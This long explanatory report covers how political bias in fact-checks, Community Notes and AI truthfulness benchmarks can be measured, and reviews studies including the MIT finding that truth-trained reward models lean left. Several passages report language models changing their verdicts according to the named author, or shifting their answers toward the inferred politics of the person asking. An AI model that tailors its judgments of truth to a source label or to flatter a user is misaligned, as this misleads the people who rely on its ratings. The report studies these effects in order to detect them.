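A false post can't count against a party if nobody writes a note about it, and different groups of users pick different posts. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) summarises earlier findings that note writers more often choose Republicans' posts, while users who request notes disproportionately choose Democrats'. A count based on requests alone could therefore make Democrats look worse.

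Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Request a Note* that users requested notes on 2.4 million posts, but only 6.3% of the posts reached the five requests needed to alert X's most successful note writers. Of the 98,685 English-language posts they studied that had reached this threshold, 53.6% received a note. Political posts had 28.6% lower odds of receiving one than other posts, so the count probably misses many political falsehoods.

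Posts from the most right-leaning accounts had 11.4% higher odds of receiving a note than posts from the most left-leaning. This gap is much smaller than 2.3 to one, but the two figures measure different things. The 11.4% figure comes from comparing posts that users had already reported, after adjusting for topic, how misleading GPT-4.1 judged each post to be, and a score from *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*. That score reflects how often PolitiFact has found false statements by the public figures an account follows, so anyone who distrusts PolitiFact will also distrust this adjustment.

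*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Republicans made more of the requests to Grok and Democrats more of those to Perplexity, but users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts. The paper also found that both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

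Grok's verdicts are more persuasive than the other chatbot's because Grok's own failures in NewsBench leaned right. Still, the two chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated, so at least one of them rates posts unreliably. They also rated only posts that someone thought worth questioning.

### Other years and other countries

The direction of the gap could change with the news. Reason points out that Trump supporters had an obvious motive to share claims about a stolen election in 2020, and suggests that Democrats were more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. Science 2.0 argues that wealthy Democrats spread many of today's false claims about vaccines before Republicans adopted them. Neither offers comparable data for those earlier periods.

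Mosleh reports a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, so the result isn't unique to the 2020 data. But its size seems to vary. In the fact-checks from PolitiFact and Snopes, false statements mentioned Republicans less often than true statements did, and this difference was larger during Trump's first term than during Obama's presidency.

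The seven datasets include a survey experiment in 16 countries, in which conservatives shared more unambiguously false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. A biased answer key is less likely to explain this result because the claims were settled, but the experiment covered only one subject. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found that mainstream conservative politicians in Germany and the UK shared links to slightly lower-quality news than their counterparts on the left did. The gap was much smaller than in the US, and there was no evidence that it was growing.

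German Community Notes show no clear political lean. *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* (2025), by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, analysed almost 9,000 notes from January 2024 to January 2025. Nearly 1,700 won enough support for X to show them. Posts by the Greens received the most proposed notes, but raters found only 4% of those notes helpful, compared with 12% of notes on all party posts. The centre-left SPD had the most helpful notes, while the conservative CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD were in the middle.

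These results suggest that the algorithm doesn't automatically produce the American ratio, but they don't show that German parties are equally truthful. A few politicians account for much of some parties' totals, and the analysis did not measure how many false posts each party made. HIIG warns that a numerical balance between parties doesn't make the notes objective.

### From posts to benchmark items

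All these studies concern what people say or share online, mostly on one platform. Even the American results describe politically active users, not the average Republican or Democrat. A benchmark for language models is further removed from the average partisan, because its authors decide how many items correct falsehoods popular on the right and how many correct falsehoods popular on the left.

Suppose a set of 100 political questions copied the 70:30 split among helpful Community Notes, with 70 questions about the right's falsehoods and 30 about the left's. A model that repeated 10% of the right's falsehoods and none of the left's would lose 7 points, while a model with the opposite fault would lose 3. With an even split, each would lose 5. The uneven split might suit a test of how well a chatbot handles the falsehoods that circulate on X, but it would be a poor basis for a general truthfulness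 score because it would penalise one model more than twice as heavily as another for the same rate of error.

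## How to test a rating for political bias

A total score doesn't show whether the falsehoods tested are split 70:30 between two political sides, but anyone with the list of questions can count them. Most other useful tests are nearly as simple. The tester changes one thing, such as the author's name or the raters' politics, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the verdicts change. These tests don't require knowing how often each side makes false claims.

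### Auditing the choice of items

An item audit starts by sorting the political questions by which side more often makes the mistake each one tests for. For example, a question about whether fraud decided the 2020 US election tests for a mistake more common on the right, while one about whether Russia altered the vote count in 2016 tests for a mistake more common on the left. People from both parties should do the sorting, because a single sorter could have the same blind spots as the person who wrote the questions.

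Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, sorted 80 news items in a similar way. A politically balanced group of 385 online raters read 10 items each, assumed the items were accurate and said whether each one favoured liberals, conservatives or neither. Raters from two survey platforms gave very similar answers on average.

The tester then compares the mix of items with a sample drawn by a rule that ignores politics. For example, Clemm von Hohenberg drew 40 items at random from 775,282 Google News articles and took another 40 from 710 claims that three fact-checking sites had rated completely true or completely false. Clemm von Hohenberg replaced any item that was non-political or made no factual claim with another random draw. The final sample had 49 true items and 31 false ones.

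The choice of headlines can affect whether a test finds a partisan difference. An earlier experiment used 24 headlines and found that Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling fake news from real. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalyzed it by dropping a random third of the headlines, 500 times over, always keeping the balance of true and false and of left and right. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of the shorter sets. Some of that loss would occur with any shorter test, because a score based on 16 headlines is noisier than one based on 24. Still, anyone who builds a benchmark could do the same with its political questions and see whether the ranking of models changes.

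A small set of questions can look lopsided by chance. If a benchmark has 20 political questions and each was equally likely to target either side, a split of 14 to 6 or worse would occur about 12% of the time. With 100 questions, a split of 70 to 30 or worse would occur less than 0.01% of the time.

An item audit can't determine which population of claims to sample. Samples of all political news, all checked claims and all posts that people see would contain different mixes of claims, and even a fair sample may be lopsided if one side's falsehoods are more common. The audit also doesn't test whether the answers are correct.

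Fact-checkers can also show bias in whom they choose to check. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted how often fact-checkers examined each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. After accounting for members' prominence and the quality of the news sites they linked to, the study found that Republicans were not checked more often than Democrats. This is good evidence against the simplest charge of bias, but a fact-checker could check both parties equally often and still pick one party's weakest claims.

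### Mirrored pairs

A mirrored pair is two claims that are alike in form and topic but help opposite sides. If the evidence supports both equally well, a neutral rater should give them the same score. The tester submits the claims separately, so that the comparison doesn't affect the scores, and then subtracts the score of the claim that helps the right from the score of the claim that helps the left. The average difference over many pairs shows any overall lean. The tester should also report the average size of the difference regardless of direction, because a lean to the left on guns and to the right on trade could cancel out.

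If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the tester needs about 125 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average lean of 5 points.

The hard part of testing for bias is finding claims from opposing political sides that are equally well supported, as the dispute over PolitiFact's verdicts on Trump's "no guns" claim and Biden's "cannot spread it" claim showed. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing the evidence. They might show a rater a table in which crime falls after a fictional town restricts guns, and then the same table with a note saying that the town loosened its gun laws instead. The evidence is equally strong in both versions, so a rater who finds one more convincing is responding to its conclusion.

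Manifund's *Disentangling Political Bias from Epistemic Integrity in AI Systems*, a grant proposal by the researcher David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, calls such comparisons turnabout tests. According to a 2026 progress update, the project has run them on thirty language models, using research designs, news articles, economic trends and other politically framed evidence. The models leaned left, and more capable models did not do noticeably better. Telling the models to be rigorous, or to ignore irrelevant political cues, only partly reduced the lean. The update gives no effect sizes, so readers cannot judge from it how much the lean would matter in practice.

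Invented evidence tests how a rater reasons, but most ratings depend on existing authorities. A rater could treat the fictional towns fairly and still rely on an encyclopedia that covers one side's subjects poorly. (Researchers have also used pairs of left- and right-leaning political statements to test reward models, as in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024).)

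### Swapping the label

A label swap is a form of Forethought's flip test in which the tester changes only the named author or outlet. The tester also includes a version with no name and repeats each rating a few times to see how much the verdicts vary by chance.

Germani and Spitale (2025) report the largest such experiment on language models in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 sensitive topics, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the US, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

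When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of writer and judge. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese author.

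DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author's description changed from "a person" to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale conclude that the models gave lower scores because the opinion didn't match the author, not because of hostility to a nationality. The study is strong evidence that labels can change an LLM judge's scores, but it doesn't measure partisan bias in truthfulness ratings, because its labels were nationalities and model names, and its models rated agreement, not truth.

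Party names also affect how models label statements. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked four OpenAI and Meta models whether each was positive, neutral or negative about immigration. Adding the Greens' name made "positive" 13.9 percentage points more likely than with no party name, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's made it 15.9 points less likely. Human coders had shown a similar bias in an earlier experiment, but only for those two parties, while the models also reacted to the two centrist parties.

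These shifts are easier to defend than they look, because a statement like "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, and knowing which party wrote it helps a rater interpret it. But a rater who reads one party's vague claims charitably and the other's harshly is still doing what critics of fact-checking complain about.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) turns the test into an index. If R(x, i) is a model's response to motion i when party x is named as its author, and R(–, i) is its response when no party is named, then over n motions

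index for party x = (1/n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(–, i)] × 100%.

An index of zero means that the party's name has no systematic effect. Because the index is an average, it can also be zero when the name helps on some motions and hurts on others. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, showed a consistent bias against right-wing parties on motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that attributed the same arguments to opposed organisations. The table shows the strength ratings, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave two arguments about US AI policy when they were attributed to an antiwar group and to a Republican student organisation.

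| | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Someone who tested only the civil-rights argument would have concluded that the label hardly mattered. A label swap therefore needs both texts and labels from each side.

Loi also objects to treating every effect of a label as bias. When nobody can check a claim directly, it matters who is making it. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax gives up something by doing so, which is some reason to take the argument seriously. In an exploratory run, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score for an argument to reform Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the named author was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. The author's name should make no difference when a rater can check the claim, as with a crime figure. It may affect the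 rating of testimony, but then the rater should give the same credit to a progressive who disagrees with other progressives.

### Hiding the outlet

Another test is to hide names from raters instead of swapping them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, half of the lay raters saw who had published each article and half did not. The ratings of those who saw the publisher correlated slightly better with the fact-checkers' ratings, by 0.03 to 0.06. Hiding the outlet may therefore make ratings slightly less accurate. But fact-checkers who research an article will almost always learn who published it, so part of the improvement could reflect opinions of the outlet that they share with the lay raters.

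AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets, regularly runs blind surveys. In one, reported in *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), 438 people rated headlines and stories from five outlets with the branding removed. On a scale from −9 (left) to +9 (right), the averages were −5.08 for MS NOW, −1.52 for CBS News and +3.5 for The Daily Wire. Democrats, independents and Republicans all placed CBS News slightly to the left, and without the branding they could not have relied on its reputation. They differed more on The Daily Wire, which Republicans rated "Lean Right" and Democrats rated "Right".

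The survey measures perceived lean, not truth, and used only ten pieces of content from each outlet. It had no comparison group that saw the branding, so it can't show how much the branding would have changed the answers. But the same method would work for testing source reliability scores. If an outlet's score depends on its articles, it should stay about the same when raters don't know which outlet published them.

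### Changing who asks

A language model may also respond to the apparent politics of the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left by default. When the person asking was a conservative Republican, the models moved right about eight times as far as they moved left for a left-wing asker. The paper concludes that audits partly measure how a model responds to the person it infers is asking. Some of the imbalance may simply arise because models that already lean left have less room to move further left. Either way, tests of an LLM judge should vary the user's stated politics.

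Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test to facts in *Consistency AI*. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating the request for 100 fictional people who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and other characteristics. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A model's score is the average similarity between the answers different people received. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, and Grok-3 was the most consistent.

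This benchmark measures whether a model tells everyone the same things, not whether those things are true, so a model that told everyone the same falsehood would score very well. A model that gave a farmer and a nurse different but equally true facts about the job market would lose points. The similarity measure is also rough, because "crime rose" and "crime fell" are similar sentences with opposite meanings.

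### Swapping the raters

In a rater swap, a second panel with different politics rates the same claims, and the tester counts the verdicts that change. Many would change even if both panels had the same politics, so the tester also needs a control panel whose politics match the first panel's. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three professional fact-checkers put an article in the same category only 49.3% of the time, and they agreed less about political articles than about others.

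Suppose a control panel changes 16 of 200 verdicts and a second panel, from the other party, changes 40. Roughly 24 of those 40 changes are then due to the second panel's politics. Their direction matters as well. If 35 of the 40 help the second panel's side, the original verdicts depended on who was judging. If 20 help each side, the second panel may just be less careful.

The number of flips also depends on how finely the scale divides ratings. Markowitz and colleagues found that the Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed only moderately on how deceptive Trump's statements were, but almost completely on whether they were false or misleading at all. A rating body could make its verdicts look robust by reporting only the broadest categories.

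*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents software that learns how each rater tends to vote and predicts how any chosen jury would decide, so raters can be swapped without collecting new votes. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries to judge whether comments were toxic, 14% of the verdicts changed. This isn't an estimate for truthfulness ratings, since toxicity is more a matter of opinion and the new verdicts were predictions rather than real votes. The software can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. It would be useful for fact-checkers to publish the size of that change next to each verdict, because a "false" rating that could be reversed by replacing one rater deserves much less trust than one that would stay the same if half the panel were replaced.

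Testers have to decide which political differences between raters to test. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) found that online raters who opposed a wall on the US border with Mexico were better at telling true statements from false ones than raters who supported it, while raters' views on climate made no significant difference. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports no significant difference by stated party. The verdicts could therefore stay the same when Republicans replace Democrats but change when opponents of the wall replace supporters. Both studies also take some of their correct answers from PolitiFact, so their results wouldn't show a critic of PolitiFact which group was right.

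### Finding the items that one side misses

Makers of school and admission tests have a method called differential item functioning (DIF) for finding questions that work differently for different groups. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology teachers, explains that because groups may differ in overall knowledge, the tester compares only people with similar scores and checks whether one group still does much worse on a particular item.

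A tester can apply this to a truthfulness benchmark by giving its questions to members of the public. Suppose 200 supporters of Party A and 200 of Party B each answered 80% of the non-political items correctly. On one political item, 150 of the A supporters (75%) gave the benchmark's answer, compared with 90 of the B supporters (45%). The odds of giving that answer are 150 to 50, or 3, for A and 90 to 110, or 0.82, for B. The odds ratio is 3 ÷ 0.82, or about 3.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups were equally likely to give the benchmark's answer, and test-makers usually call the difference large when the ratio is above about 1.9.

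In practice people have many different scores, and the Mantel-Haenszel method combines them. At each score level, let a and b be the numbers of A supporters who get the item right and wrong, c and d the same numbers for B supporters, and n the total. Then

odds ratio = Σ(ad/n) ÷ Σ(bc/n),

where each sum covers all the score levels. With the single level in the example, this is (150 × 110) ÷ (50 × 90), which is again 3.7.

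The tutorial *Checking Equity* matches people on their total scores. A political audit should match them on only the non-political items, because if many political items are slanted the same way, they lower one party's totals and the matching partly hides the slant. Equal totals don't show that the items are unbiased either, since the tutorial includes a simulated test on which two groups have identical score distributions even though some items are biased against one group.

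A high odds ratio shows that an item is contested but not who is right. If B supporters miss a question on the causes of global warming, they may believe something false, the answer key may be wrong, or the wording may suggest a political position they reject. *Checking Equity* describes a large difference that was fair. On a Czech medical school's admission test, women did better than men on a question about childhood illnesses, probably because they spent more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know the answer.

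Large differences of this kind are common in research on politics. *Registered Report* examined psychological questionnaires in the US and the Netherlands and found that, depending on the questionnaire, 0% to 92% of items worked differently for people with different ideologies, though correcting for this often left the main conclusions unchanged. *An Analysis of ANES Items and Their Use* found that political knowledge scores based on a major US election survey do not allow valid comparisons between many groups, but that a well-chosen subset of the questions does. A benchmark could similarly report its score with and without the contested items.

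If testers check 100 fair items at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look biased by chance, so they should correct for multiple comparisons.

### Forecasts and changes of belief

Forecasts can be tested for bias without an agreed authority, because the outcomes eventually become known. A tester can ask a model or a panel for probabilities and, once the outcomes are known, compare the errors on events that each party wanted. Suppose a model gives an average probability of 60% to 200 events that Democrats wanted and 40% to 200 that Republicans wanted, and half of each group happens. The model has overestimated the Democrats' chances by 10 percentage points and underestimated the Republicans' by the same amount. The events need to be fairly independent, because a single election night can decide dozens of them in the same party's favor.

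However, forecasting is a narrow test. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, which describes experiments with several measures of truth-seeking, found no relation between how well instructions worked for forecasting and how well they worked for judging academic papers. Good election forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model will judge claims about the past fairly.

A different check looks at how a model changes its mind. A rational reasoner's changes of belief should not be predictable from what it believed beforehand. If you already know that an hour's thought will make you more confident of something, you have reason to be more confident now. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In symbols, if b is the starting belief and Δb the change,

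E[Δb | b] = 0.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models. They recorded how probable a model seemed to think a claim was at the start of its reasoning and again later, and then fitted the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The slope β₁ is the score. A positive slope means the model's estimates tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. With a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 90% will, on average, gain 4 percentage points more than one that starts at 50%.

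Researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for judging academic papers and 0.103 for questions from a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. The researchers could not show the same for academic papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

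The score can detect a habit of confirming one's own opinions, but it doesn't measure political bias. A model that never changed its mind would always have a Δb of zero and get a perfect score, however partisan its opinions. Measurement error can also hide this habit. If the starting belief is measured too high by accident, the next reading will probably be lower, which pushes the slope down.

The test would be more useful for politics if the tester recorded every belief as the probability of the answer that the left prefers. Rational changes of belief should then average zero, and a steady drift towards one side's answers would suggest that the reasoning favours that side. The test would still miss a bias present from the start.

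### Separate scores for preference and truth-seeking

The Manifund proposal argues that most research on political bias in AI measures only which side a model favours, although a model may favour one side because the evidence does. It therefore suggests two scores. Viewpoint preference (VP) measures how far a model speaks more favourably of some people, institutions or views than of others. Epistemic integrity (EI) measures how well it seeks the truth, based on turnabout tests, its ability to present each side's arguments convincingly, its recall of facts and its forecasts. Ideological bias (IB) combines the two:

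IB = VP × (1 − EI).

A model with a preference of 0.6 and an integrity of 0.9 has a bias of 0.06. Lowering its integrity to 0.5 raises the bias to 0.30. If its integrity is perfect, its bias is zero whatever its preference.

Keeping the scores separate is a good idea because a model can then agree with one party more often without that automatically counting against it, and a regulator can say which property it cares about. Research on people also suggests that the two properties are distinct. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, which used balanced sets of left- and right-leaning items, found that people's ability to tell good evidence from bad was only weakly related to their political bias.

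The formula is less convincing. A model could get a high overall integrity score from facts, forecasts and reasoning about non-political subjects even if it handled political evidence badly, and that high score would lower its measured bias. The formula should therefore use integrity scores from political questions only. It also gives a model with no overall preference a bias of zero, even if its integrity is terrible. Publishing the two scores side by side instead of multiplying them would avoid both problems.

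### LLM judges that share the bias

Many of these tests involve thousands of answers, which testers often grade with another language model. If that model has the same bias as the one under test, it will grade biased answers as neutral. In Loi's exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 presented the arguments and judged the transcripts, and in 15 of the 26 runs it was also the model under test. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the other models' beliefs. Its readings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, but each person covered no more than 20 problems.

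Using judges from several companies gives only limited protection against bias. The four models that Germani and Spitale tested came from the US, China and France, yet each agreed with almost everything the others wrote when the source was hidden. This may partly be because the statements were moderate, but models trained on much of the same text could easily make the same mistakes. Spitale calls language models "useful assistants, but never judges" in a University of Zurich article.

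That rule is too strict for testing. A label swap only compares an LLM judge's two scores with each other, so no other judge is needed. Checking forecasts requires only a record of what happened. The risk is greatest when a model has to decide whose mistake an item targets, or whether two claims have equal support. People from both parties should check a random sample of those decisions, and the tester should report how often they disagree with the model, with separate rates for claims that help each side. An overall agreement of 86%, like that of the judges in NewsBench, could mean 92% on one side's claims and 80% on the other's.

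### A minimal audit

A rating body could publish a useful audit without running every test. For a benchmark or fact-checking programme with a few hundred political items, it could include:

- **The items.** The population they came from, the rule for choosing them, and how many target each side's mistakes according to a politically balanced panel.
- **A label swap.** How many verdicts change, and in which direction, when the rater sees no author and when the rater sees an author from the other party.
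- **A rater swap.** The verdicts of Democratic and Republican raters separately, together with the number of flips when a second panel with the same politics repeats the work.
- **The contested items.** Every item that matched supporters of the two parties answer very differently, the reason for keeping it, and the final scores without it.
- **The data.** Individual ratings with raters' names removed, so that critics can repeat the analysis.

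The body should announce the tests and cut-offs before it sees the results, for the same reason that it should fix its threshold for calling a claim false. It should also let an outside group choose some of the items for the swaps, because otherwise it could pick only those on which it expects to do well.

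## Whether training models on truth makes them lean left

A benchmark could pass every test in such an audit and still have political effects, because developers also use truthfulness data to train models. A model that learns to prefer true statements about apes and planets might also come to prefer one party's positions on labour unions. Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT reported something like this in their 2024 paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, which is the origin of the claim that training on truth makes models lean left.

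### The experiment

Fulay and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first tested three reward models that other groups had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three gave left-leaning political statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones. The gap was wider in the larger models, though the models also differed in their training data.

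People's preferences can obviously be political, so the team then trained reward models on truth alone. They started from Pythia, a family of language models whose training text is public, at three sizes: 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned to score true statements above false ones from one of four datasets:

- TruthfulQA
- FEVER, a set of claims about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia
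- SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions
- 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, such as "orangutans are great apes" and "chameleons cannot change color"

This gave 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the team trained each one five times on different splits of the data.

The political test used TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of opposing left- and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should mandate paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide whether to offer it. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

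If the 12 combinations were independent and each equally likely to lean either way, at least 11 would lean left only about 0.3% of the time. But they aren't independent. All the models belong to the Pythia family and were tested on the same TwinViews pairs, so a quirk of either could have skewed all 12 results.

### The size of the gap on each topic

Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the gap varies by topic. For each topic,

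lead of right-leaning statements = main effect + topic term.

The main effect is −0.050 for the truth-trained models and −0.516 for the ordinary reward models. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The main effect is the gap on a baseline topic, which the paper doesn't identify, and not an average across topics. The gap on any other topic is the main effect plus that topic's term. The table shows this sum for seven of the 15 listed topics.

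| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The truth-trained models favoured the right-leaning side on five of the 15 topics, but only on the death penalty by more than about 0.03.

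Fulay and colleagues name climate as one of the topics with an especially strong left lean. That is true of the ordinary reward models, but in the truth-trained models the climate term is only −0.016, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so their lean on climate is about the same as on the baseline topic. This matters because climate is where one would most expect training on scientific facts to favour the left.

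The gaps in the truth-trained models are also small. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for turning two scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a reward model prefers the first answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A gap of 0.05 corresponds to choosing the left-leaning statement 51% of the time. The gap of 0.23 on labour unions corresponds to 56%, and the ordinary reward models' gap on climate corresponds to 80%.

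Small gaps can still matter if a developer trains hard on the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard theory, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × gap), where β is how strongly training follows the reward. With a gap of 0.05, the odds rise by 5% if β is 1 and by 65% if β is 10.

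### Political content and style in the training data

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the truthfulness datasets contained political content. They searched each dataset for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets was political, and few of those examples had any partisan lean. One that may have had a lean was a science question whose answer attributes recent global warming to human actions. The team removed the political examples before training, so those examples can't explain the result.

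A keyword search can miss political questions, however. The paper's samples from TruthfulQA include one about what proportion of Canadians are straight, which some readers would call political. But a few such questions seem unlikely to produce a lean in models that were also trained on three other datasets.

The other explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing those words. To test this, the team trained a much simpler program that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the GPT-4 and Gemini statements, this program showed a similar political pattern, so style is probably the best explanation there. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to those of the reward models. Even without the GPT-4 and Gemini statements, at least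 eight of the remaining nine combinations leaned left.

This test rules out simple word patterns but not subtler cues, such as a negative tone. In the published samples, many false FEVER claims deny something, such as Usain Bolt's ability to compete in sports. Several right-leaning TwinViews statements also object to something, saying that a universal basic income "discourages work" or that clean energy subsidies "distort the market". A neural network could connect these denials and objections even if they share no words.

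Research on how models represent truth makes this more plausible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth detectors attached to a model's early layers mostly respond to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that only capable models have a consistent internal representation of truth. The smallest Pythia models may therefore have learned something other than truth from the same data.

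### Associations from pretraining

Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may pick up political associations in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. If factual writing and left-leaning writing often appear together, a model that learns to reward one may also reward the other. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, similarly told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one task can bring out unexpected biases (*Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*).

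The 2024 paper didn't test this idea, but Christian and colleagues later showed that reward models inherit values from pretraining. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical data. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. The difference was present in the original language models, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference examples.

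Fulay and colleagues' training was much shorter. Their generated dataset had about 2,000 pairs, and they used 1,600 for training. With 128 pairs per update and a single pass through the data, the model was updated only about 13 times, so Pythia's initial associations probably survived. But Christian and colleagues did not measure left and right, so their study shows that inheritance is possible but doesn't establish that it caused this lean.

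Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, provide more direct evidence. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The training used 9,192 uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia, with about a fifth held out for testing. They then applied the probes to 360 disputed claims about subjects such as election integrity and climate change. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, the probes classed most of the liberal claims as true, and the main probe's median probability that a liberal claim was true was 86%.

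When the researchers told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median for the same liberal claims fell well below 50%. The probe was unchanged and still judged ordinary facts accurately. So on disputed claims, a truth detector partly picks up the viewpoint the model has adopted. This supports the idea that the lean comes from associations in the model rather than from the facts used for training. It is not a replication, though, because the probes did not change the model, and Llama, unlike Pythia, had already been trained as a chat assistant.

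### Bias in the test pairs

The lean could also come from TwinViews, because GPT-3.5 may have written the left's positions more sympathetically or sensibly than the right's. Two of the researchers read samples and found no statements labeled with the wrong side, and two language models mostly agreed with the labels. These checks show that the statements match their labels, but they don't show that the two statements in a pair are equally well made.

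There are some signs that the left- and right-leaning statements are not evenly matched. Gemma gave left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning statements only a 65% probability of being conservative. One published pair contrasts a statement supporting equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with one saying that marriage should be only between a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The second statement makes two claims, one of them about harm, so the pair differs in more than its politics.

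Asking conservatives and progressives to write their own sides' statements would be a good test, as would asking them to rate how well each pair matches. The question also affects later research that reuses the dataset, such as Yoo and Shin's *Fair or Framed?* (2025), which studies political bias in AI-written news.

### Whether left-leaning statements are better supported

Perhaps the truth-trained models prefer left-leaning statements because more of them are true. Hagendorff (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, which claims that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, because honesty means following expert consensus and harmlessness overlaps with progressive morality. On this account, the MIT result probably reflects the scientific consensus on matters like climate and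 public health.

The regression gives little support to that reading. The truth-trained models leaned no further left on climate than on the baseline topic, and they were close to even on healthcare. They leaned furthest left on labour unions, where there is no comparable consensus on who is right. Most of the published TwinViews samples are also proposals about what the government should do, such as "paid family leave should be mandated by law", which facts alone can't make true.

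Some pairs do contain factual claims, such as whether clean energy investment creates jobs, and the evidence may favour the left on some of these. Nobody has separated the factual claims from the rest, but a politically mixed panel could identify them and rate the evidence for each. If the lean disappeared among equally supported claims, Hagendorff's explanation would be much more plausible.

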